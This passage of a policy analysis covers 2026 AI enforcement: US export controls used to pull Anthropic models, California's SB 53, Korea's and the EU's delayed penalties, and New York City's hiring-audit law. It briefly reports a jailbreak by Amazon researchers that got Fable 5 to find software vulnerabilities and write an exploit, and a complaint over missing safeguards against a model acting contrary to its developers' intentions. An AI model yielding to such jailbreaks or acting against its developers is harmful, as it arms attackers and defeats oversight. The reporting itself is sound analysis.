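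The largest AI developers also remained under scrutiny. On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. Each demand was more than 50 pages long, with questions about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which cites the same report. The agency also planned to question executives. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) linked the demands to growing public concern about the most advanced models. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

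These demands are compatible with the Rytr decision. The AI Action Plan's review covers only investigations that began under the previous administration. If a developer advertised its safeguards while knowing they had failed, the FTC could bring an ordinary deception case. But a demand for documents is only a first step, and the FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

### States that kept the older theories

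In July 2025, less than three months after the executive order on disparate impact, Massachusetts attorney general Andrea Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. Her office alleged that Earnest's AI underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants because it used the average loan default rate at each applicant's college, as Sallie Mae had done. The office also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for discrimination and had automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. Earnest admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to test its models and keep records of how it uses them.

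Massachusetts relied on its own consumer protection law as well as federal lending law. The state-law claim makes similar cases easier to bring now that Regulation B has changed, because the CFPB cannot rewrite a state statute. A national lender may therefore keep testing its model even if no federal agency asks it to. But a state acts mainly for its own residents, so applicants in states without an active attorney general or a suitable law have less protection.

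The FTC may try to limit what states can require. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement saying that an AI company may be deceiving consumers if it steers a model's answers towards undisclosed aims. Arnold & Porter (2026) explain that an executive order had told the agency to set out how Section 5 would override state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The order cited Colorado's AI law, since revised, as an example. EFF (2026), the digital rights group, objected that the proposal would violate free speech by making the FTC judge which answers are accurate enough, and that the agency cannot override state laws that Congress has left in place. In his Rytr dissent, Ferguson had also raised free speech and said that Congress never gave the FTC power to regulate AI.

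## Frontier models: selective enforcement in Washington and California

An FTC case can take years, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department took two AI models off the market worldwide within hours by sending a letter to their developer, Anthropic. It lifted the restrictions 18 days later in return for promises about future models. In the meantime, OpenAI limited the release of its own new model at officials' request. California regulates the same companies, the makers of the most capable or "frontier" models, through a published statute, SB 53.

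### From a voluntary framework to a forced withdrawal

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and gave only selected partners access. President Trump's response was the executive order of 2 June, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

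- ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model"
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners
- work with officials to choose those partners

The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised mandatory licensing. Elsewhere in the order he set an ordinary enforcement priority, telling the attorney general to concentrate on people who use AI to break into computers.

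Early readers disagreed about what the order meant. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* found little sign in it of a desire to regulate the industry. Dean Ball argued from the start that it actually established involuntary preapproval, as he recalls in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. The two shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was open to the public. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around some of those safeguards, and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays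 this account.

On the evening of 12 June, Commerce ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Commerce's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

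Sacks described the jailbreak as a grave danger that made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that, in its own tests, less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and accepted that the filter would also block harmless requests more often.

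Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

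The White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy requested, but did not order, that OpenAI limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI complied on 26 June, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Curi reported that the administration gave the company a "green light" on 7 July, and OpenAI launched the model publicly two days later. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) describes weeks of discussion between OpenAI's chief executive and officials including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

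When Anthropic announced the return of Fable 5, it also promised to work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation. It wanted regulation to make the resulting rules equally binding on every frontier developer.

### Why a request became hard to refuse

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to a Just Security article. But Rozenshtein says the government first used export controls to restrict access to an AI model in June.

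In a variant of the deterrence model, using this power once can affect how developers respond to later requests. Suppose officials ask a developer to delay a release, which would cost it $50 million, and a forced withdrawal would cost it $500 million. Agreeing has the lower expected cost if the developer thinks a refusal carries more than a 10% chance of a forced withdrawal. Before 12 June it could reasonably have put that chance near zero. Afterwards, officials no longer had to make a threat, because the developer had seen a competitor lose two models within days of refusing a request, at least on Sacks's account. This applies even to a developer that has broken no law, because the letter itself creates the duty to get a licence.

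The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, draws the same inference about OpenAI in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, arguing that the company must have noticed what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI said a short preview was the strongest path to broader availability within weeks, which is compatible with that inference. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since both companies already had agreements to give a Commerce institute access to major new models before release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. But letting officials test a model is less of a burden on a company than making its customers wait.

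The government kept its leverage over Anthropic after the controls were lifted, since Lutnick could restore them. Companies were in a similar position under the TikTok suspension, when they depended on a promise that the president could withdraw. Anthropic offered the government expanded early access, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for its research. The company presented some of this as a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation, so it is hard to tell how much of the offer resulted from the controls.

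The administration's dispute with Anthropic made its motives harder to judge. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic was fighting the designation in court. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable cyber capabilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes a critic who suspected the order was an attempt to hurt a company the administration disliked.

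The limits on GPT-5.6 are some evidence against that explanation, because OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration. Officials also gave security reasons for restricting both companies, including the risk that Chinese or Russian military and intelligence agencies would misuse the models. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot check whether the government treated the two companies alike.

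### A licensing system without published criteria

By October some critics were calling the result a licensing system. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, uses the term "de facto". It lists several unknowns, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a participating developer may still share models with foreign governments.

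In the earlier article for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argued that no single step created a licensing regime, but that the administration now decided what standards a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it. He accepted that another administration might also have restricted Mythos. His main concern was how easily officials could abuse a secret process. As a hypothetical, he described officials giving one political party's national committee early access to a model before an election and denying it to the other party's.

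*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that officials had begun to decide which companies and organisations could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made themselves. It also reports that a White House official told CNBC the administration does not approve private companies' releases.

The June order's disclaimer states only that the section on the voluntary framework authorises no licensing. Commerce acted against Anthropic under a separate export statute, so the order and the letter can be formally consistent. Together, they still gave developers reason to wait for approval.

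A true licensing system would normally tell applicants what they must show, how long a decision takes and how to appeal. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Under the order, the National Security Agency applies a test of advanced cyber capabilities, but the threshold is classified and officials have no deadline for answering a developer. The law firm Wilson Sonsini concludes that a developer can do little to challenge a finding that its model is covered.

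Publishing the tests could show attackers what to look for or let developers train their models to pass, which is a plausible reason for secrecy. That reason would not explain withholding the deadlines, the dispute procedure or the rules for choosing partners.

A developer also cannot tell which flaws will lead the government to intervene after release. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, the same standard would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. It is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. If the government adopted something similar, developers could better predict its response, though they would have helped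 write the test used to judge them.

Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for a regular process. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government relies on emergency controls and private pressure because there is no trusted evaluation process.

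### What a court could review

On 23 June an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) recounts, so no judge ruled on the order.

The government can often end such litigation by withdrawing the restriction. In a dispute over arms-export licences, a company's appeal was still pending when the State Department dropped its policy of refusing the company's applications. The D.C. Circuit (2007) then dismissed the appeal as moot and vacated the lower court's judgment.

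A judge who reached the merits would have faced the novel question of whether giving a foreigner access to Fable is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if it amounts to a "release" of the technology. A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. Commerce's export bureau had said in 2016 that potential access to technology was not a release, and it had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

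Commerce could reply that foreign developers can extract a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because the rules do not treat giving someone a finished program as a release of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct that code. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers might be controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyber weapon, but the letter covered the models as a whole, not particular answers.

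The letter also cited a regulation about military-intelligence users from specific countries, including China and Russia, but the letter itself barred nearly all foreigners. Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses it meant. These are serious weaknesses, but Congress exempted most decisions under the export statute from the Administrative Procedure Act. A challenger would therefore have to show that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that it had reasoned badly.

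Congress would probably not have received the letter for review either. The Congressional Review Act, which GAO applied to the announcement about chip exports, exempts rules about a particular party.

OpenAI would have had even less to challenge, because it agreed to a request. The June order gives nobody enforceable rights, and a Just Security article about the order argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system without a basis in statute. But the administration does not need such a system while developers comply voluntarily.

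Courts can sometimes treat official pressure as coercion. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, sue a New York insurance regulator for allegedly offering to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The case is a clear example of enforcement discretion used as leverage, but it concerned an attempt to punish political advocacy. To rely on this precedent, an AI developer would have to connect a delayed release to protected speech and be willing to sue the officials whose approval it wanted.

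### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A large developer must:

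- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments
- send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from using its models internally
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury
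- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework

A catastrophic risk is, broadly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

A developer can look up the computing-power threshold and estimate before training whether its model will cross it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* calls this an advantage, but warns that changes after training can make a model more capable while using too little computing power to put it over the threshold. Washington's classified tests could measure dangerous abilities more directly, but developers would have to guess what result will bring their models under the framework.

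Under SB 53, large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of their annual revenue. A developer that considered only one such fine might accept it to avoid delaying a valuable model, so the law relies heavily on developers' concern for their reputations. It also does not let the state stop a release, which Commerce in effect did with Fable 5.

### The complaint against OpenAI

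In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as "high" under its own framework. The group argued that this rating required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods. It said that indirect tests and its own experts' judgment indicated that this model could not do this.

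The dispute shows a problem with a law that makes companies follow rules they write themselves. If the attorney general accepts ambiguity as an excuse, developers benefit from writing vaguely. If he penalises OpenAI under a stricter reading of its framework than it intended, developers have reason to promise less. SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, but has no similar exception for failing to follow the framework.

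Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, so the Midas Project cannot sue OpenAI for it. His office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it is still investigating or has decided not to act. They can still judge the accusation by comparing OpenAI's framework with its report on the model, a check that Commerce's letter to Anthropic did not allow.

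California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also has leverage over OpenAI that does not depend on SB 53, because he oversees charities in the state and a nonprofit controls the company. In October 2025 he agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in court in return for commitments that included safety oversight. His office published the memorandum that records these commitments.

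## Delayed and weak enforcement in South Korea, the EU and New York City

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government had already promised not to fine companies under it for at least a year. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose AI models had legal duties for a year before the European Commission could penalise them for violations. New York City has required employers to audit automated hiring tools since July 2023. It has done little to enforce the requirement, although it never announced a decision not to enforce it.

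### Korea's year without fines

The Korean Act requires companies to tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI, and to label what the product generates. Companies have heavier duties for "high-impact" AI, including a risk management plan, human supervision and records kept for five years. According to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*, this category covers ten areas, such as hiring, loan screening and healthcare, but excludes systems where a person takes part in the final decision.

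In August 2025 the government was leaning towards suspending some or all of the duties and penalties for a few years (Yoo (2025), *Grace period in South Korea AI law may only have limited impact*). A month later it decided instead to start the duties on time and delay only the fines (Yoo (2025), *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions*). The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, seems to have expected much the same result either way. Ministry documents quoted by the privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* describe the grace period as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

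The ministry's promised grace period grew to cover investigations as well as fines. In September its plan deferred fines for at least a year, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. In October a member of the governing party told the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, that both investigations and fines could hold back the industry. Bae replied that startups felt real pressure from the prospect of investigations and that the ministry was considering a grace period for those too, Asia Business Daily reported. By the day before the Act took effect, the ministry had decided to defer both and to investigate only in extremely exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation.

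The Ministry of Science and ICT gave its reasons in a November 2025 press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It said it wanted to ease the Act's introduction and give companies time to prepare, and that it had chosen to promote the industry rather than regulate it. The National Assembly had already set a one-year transition when it passed the Act in December 2024, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* explains. But companies could not have used that year to prepare in any detail, because the ministry published its transparency guideline only on 21 January 2026, one day before the duties began. This delay is a good argument for some grace period, although the ministry itself caused it.

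### What the delay took away

The largest fine under the Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which Min calls nominal. In the deterrence model, the threat of a single fine, even a certain one, would not lead a company to comply if compliance cost more than the fine. Postponing the fine therefore changed very little for a large company.

Postponing investigations probably changed more. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim explains that the minister may investigate after learning of a suspected violation or receiving a complaint. The ministry can then order a company to correct the violation or suspend the activity. Losing a product for a month could cost far more than $20,000. An investigation also takes up staff time and may become public. Startups evidently worried about investigations, since those were what Bae mentioned.

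Korea's policy resembles the American student-loan on-ramp, which kept payments due but delayed penalties, except that Korea's has no fixed end date. The ministry promised "at least" a year, so it can extend the period without breaking that promise. Companies know the earliest date on which the ministry might fine them, but not when the deferral will end. The deferral covers only the AI Basic Act. Min argues that the country's data protection law, which has an established enforcement agency, is the only Korean law strong enough to regulate AI seriously.

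Civil society groups objected to the delay and to the Act's narrow scope. Oh Byung-il, who directs the Digital Justice Network, pointed out that the Korean Act bans nothing, while the EU's bans some uses, such as emotion recognition at work (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*). Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has praised Korea's emphasis on guidance over punishment in the first year as a reference for other countries (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). AWS sells AI services to Korean companies, so it has an interest in light enforcement.

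### Advice in place of penalties

The ministry offered companies help while it withheld the fines. On 22 January it opened a support desk inside the Korea Artificial Intelligence Software Industry Association, a trade group (Asia Business Daily's *On Day One of the AI Basic Law, 'On-Site Support' Begins*). Some of the experts who helped draft the detailed rules answer the questions. They keep consultations confidential and take anonymous enquiries, so a company can describe a product that may not comply without exposing itself. The desk aims to answer general questions within three days and those needing legal review within 14, according to Kabar's *S. Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law*. The ministry also planned to help pay for certification and impact assessments. A company can ask the ministry to decide whether a system counts as high-impact, which normally takes 30 days.

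*AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September, of which 212 concerned transparency and 117 asked whether a system was high-impact. The enquiries show that some companies took the law seriously without any threat of a fine, and that much remained unclear after eight months. Under the ministry's guideline, for example, a company may mark AI-generated content with an invisible watermark, but it must also tell the user at least once in text or speech. Companies complained that this defeated the purpose of an invisible mark. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, said that the meaning of "significant impact", which decides whether a system is high-impact, depends on one's point of view. Sun wanted the government to define it in binding law instead of a notice.

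The rules may also change. Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act (안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from the labelling duty. Another would classify AI that assigns work or manages staff as high-impact, and a third would require companies to limit what their AI agents may do. Because some of the bills would reduce companies' duties and others would add to them, a company can't safely assume that waiting will make compliance cheaper.

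### Whether Korea will extend the period

The grace period is due to end in January 2027. On 8 December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, the main employers' group, said it had asked the government to extend the period (김, 2026, *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*). The government had not yet announced a decision. The federation argued that the transparency standards were unclear and the notice on high-impact AI was unfinished. One developer told the federation that a company that builds its systems around provisional standards may have to rebuild them when the standards change.

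The ministry's timetable supports the federation's argument on high-impact AI. The ministry is rewriting its guideline on that category and hopes to finish in January, but has given itself until the middle of 2027, according to Seoul Shinmun's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). If the grace period ends on time and the guideline comes out in June, the ministry could fine companies for five months under criteria it is still revising. The argument is weaker for the basic duty to tell users they are dealing with AI, which a company can meet with a notice on the screen. The ministry could begin enforcing that duty while it finishes the criteria for high-impact AI.

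김 also cites a survey of 101 startups in which only 2% had made a plan to comply and were preparing. The organisers of a parliamentary round table published it in January 2026, when the Act took effect, so it shows how few startups were ready then but not whether the grace period helped. A second survey of the same startups would be much better evidence of that. If most still have no plan, the delay has mainly postponed the work, and another year might do the same.

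### Duties before powers in the EU

The text of the EU's AI Act delays enforcement of some duties until after they take effect. Since 2 August 2025, a developer that releases a new general-purpose model has had to document it, publish a summary of the training data and follow a policy on copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. But the Act gave the Commission power to fine these developers only from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

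During that first year, the Commission's AI Office had no power to fine developers. The absence of fines therefore reflected the legislature's decision rather than the Office's discretion. For developers, the year worked much like Korea's grace period, except that the statute set the end date and officials could not change it.

The AI Office used discretion in how it treated developers that signed its code of practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 that sets out ways to meet the new duties. The Commission said that if a signatory did not carry out every commitment immediately, the office would assume good faith and help it comply rather than treat it as having broken the code. Developers that did not sign could expect more requests for information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

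The Commission gave up little by making this promise, because it could not yet fine anybody. Signatories mainly gained some reassurance that officials would not hold a slow start against them later. The leniency was due to end in August 2026, when the Commission said it would start enforcing all the duties with fines. Unlike the Korean ministry, the Commission offered leniency only to companies that made commitments in return.

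### Why postponing a duty is different

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, by up to 16 months. Asahi Research Center's *AI活用と規制の綱引き* (2026) describes this as a concession to large technology companies and the American government, which had complained that strict rules would hold back innovation. The Commission's official reasons were that the technical standards companies would use to comply were late and that many member states had been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the rules.

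The European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted the delay in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, as the law firm White & Case notes. The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026. The new dates come from the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Duties | Original start | Start now | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | Commission, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
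| General-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged | Commission |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and lending | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Mostly national authorities |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | National authorities |

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk hiring systems do not yet apply in 2026, so an employer that uses such a system without meeting them is not breaking the Act. A Korean company that fails to label a generated video is breaking the law, and avoids a fine only because the ministry has promised not to impose one. The EU employer does not have to worry that the next Commission will take a different view, or that a national authority or a competitor will try to enforce the requirements first. It must still obey other laws, including those on discrimination and data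 protection.

The Digital Omnibus was also harder to adopt than a promise not to enforce. It took eight months, needed the agreement of the Parliament and the governments, and came into force only six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. If the negotiations had lasted another week, those duties would have applied in countries that had not yet chosen anyone to enforce them. The authorities would then have faced strong pressure to promise leniency until the legislature finished.

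A legislature's decision to delay a law can still be a bad one. People whom an AI system wrongly rejects for a loan lose the same protection for 16 months whether lawmakers or officials postpone it, and companies can lobby both. But opponents of the delay could argue against it before the vote, and reversing it would take another vote. In Korea, the ministry can end or extend the grace period by itself.

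### The AI Office since August 2026

*EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* (이 and 남, 2026) reports that the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule in August, along with the Act's transparency duties. The Digital Omnibus did not change the date for these powers. The Commission does not appear to have fined a model developer by early December.

Four months is too short a time to conclude that the Commission has chosen to be lenient. It has to collect documents, possibly test the model, and hear the developer before it can impose a fine. It was similarly slow under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It opened its first formal case, against the social network X, in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. Better early evidence would be whether the AI Office has asked developers for information or evaluated their models, but it can do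 both without telling the public.

Staffing also limits the EU's AI Office. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but they also work on research funding, industrial policy and international cooperation, so fewer were available to check models. National authorities are responsible for most of the remaining work, and many member states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to name them. A country without an authority cannot enforce the rules even if its government wants to, and an official statement of enforcement priorities would make no difference to a company there.

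### New York's hiring law and the silent employers

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have the tool independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and give candidates in the city ten business days' notice. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection postponed enforcement twice while it finished the rules, and began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

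The auditor calculates a ratio like the one Relman Colfax used for Upstart, comparing each group with the group that the tool selects most often. The employer may keep using the tool even if a group's ratio is very low. The law relies on publicity, so it has little effect if employers publish nothing.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5% of the total, and notices to candidates from 13.

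Those figures did not prove that the others had broken the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the department's rules, this means that the tool's score must be the only factor, count for more than any other, or override a person's conclusion. Employers decide whether their tools meet this test and do not have to report their decision. A company may publish no audit because it hires without software, because its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, or because it ignores the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell from a missing audit whether a company has complied.

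Nearly all of the published audits reported ratios above the four-fifths mark in the federal guidelines. This may be because most tools met that standard, or because employers with worse results decided that the law did not cover their tools and kept their audits private.

### The comptroller's audit

In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025), the New York state comptroller audited the department's own work. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in roughly two years. The auditors tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 helpline about automated hiring tools. In three quarters of the calls, operators did not direct them to the department.

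Some violations would have gone unreported even with a better helpline, because applicants who receive no notice usually don't know that the employer used a tool and so have no reason to complain. Two complaints in two years are therefore very weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. They called these violations potential because a website alone cannot show how an employer uses a tool, which is much the same reason Wright and colleagues were cautious. The gap between one and 17 is too large for this limitation alone to explain. Department officials said they lacked the technical expertise to assess the tools, but they had not asked the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for help. The department broadly accepted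 the auditors' recommendations to improve how it handles complaints and looks for violations.

Small penalties do not explain the weak results. The department can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation. At the highest rate, a year of violations would cost more than $500,000. The maximum in Korea is much smaller, but Korean companies know that the ministry might start fining them in January 2027, whereas New York employers had little reason to expect a fine at any time.

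### Telling a choice from a lack of means

An official statement is the clearest evidence that an authority has decided not to enforce a law. The Korean ministry published one, as the Commerce Department did for the chip rule. No such statement from New York City has been found, so the city's reasons have to be inferred from its actions.

The review of 32 companies suggests that officials lacked the means to enforce the law. If they had decided to ignore it, they would have had little reason to carry out a review at all. They missed most of what the auditors saw, probably because they did not know what to look for. If they had found the same 17 potential violations and closed the files, that would be evidence of deliberate non-enforcement.

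The helpline and the unused technical office are harder to classify. Telling operators where to send a call costs almost nothing, and the city already employed people who understood software. The department left these easy fixes undone, so it was not using all the means it had. That does not amount to a decision to let employers break the law, but it suggests that the law was a low priority.

The audit also changed how to interpret any later inaction. Before December 2025, the department could say that it had looked for violations and found almost none. It now has a list of potential violations and has broadly accepted the audit's recommendations. If it investigates the listed companies and still brings few cases, the law's narrow scope may be the reason. If it does not investigate them, not knowing about possible violations would no longer explain much, and understaffing would be an explanation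 only if the department had asked for more staff and the city had refused.

Budgets are useful evidence for this reason, but a shortage can result from a decision. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports that Korea's science ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 and less than 30 billion on safety and trust, a 224-fold difference. The comparison is imperfect, because data centres cost far more than inspectors and the smaller sum is not an enforcement budget. But if the ministry ends the grace period without hiring investigators, little may change for Korean companies, and the ministry will no longer have to announce that it is limiting enforcement.

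## Safe harbours for medical software, AI researchers and firms that follow a standard

A safe harbour protects only those who meet conditions set in advance, unlike South Korea's grace period, which covers every company under its AI Basic Act, including those that make no effort to comply. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long offered a safe harbour to makers of low-risk medical software. Federal prosecutors offer another to people who look for security flaws in good faith, and AI researchers have asked AI companies for something similar. Colorado and Texas passed AI statutes with protection for firms that follow a recognised risk framework, though Colorado repealed its version before it took effect.

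### What Congress removed and what the FDA tolerates

Under American law, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and many devices need the FDA's permission before they go on sale. In December 2016 Congress removed some kinds of software from the definition of a device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The agency cannot regulate that software as a device unless Congress changes the law again. The FDA accepts that other low-risk products may be devices but chooses not to enforce the device rules against them. It said on its website in 2022 that it does this because such products "pose lower risk to the public".

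The two kinds of protection can apply to very similar products. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) sorts these products by type and purpose. A low-risk app that encourages exercise and does not mention disease is not a device. A wristband sold for the same purpose depends on the FDA's restraint, because Congress excluded only software. The app also depends on that restraint if its maker adds a claim that exercise may help people live well with a chronic disease such as diabetes.

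The difference hardly matters to a developer from day to day, but a later commissioner could withdraw the FDA's restraint without asking Congress. The restraint also does not stop injured patients from suing. Under a 2008 Supreme Court decision, a device that has passed the FDA's most demanding review is largely protected from state-law claims about its safety, but that protection does not cover a device for which the agency has merely chosen not to enforce its rules.

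### The January 2026 guidance

On 6 January 2026 the FDA loosened its policy on two groups of products: software that advises health professionals, and wellness products for consumers. Congress had excluded the first group from the definition of a device if the software meets four conditions, which Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out. In short, the software must:

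- not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and sensors
- display or analyse medical information
- support a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease
- let the professional check the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software

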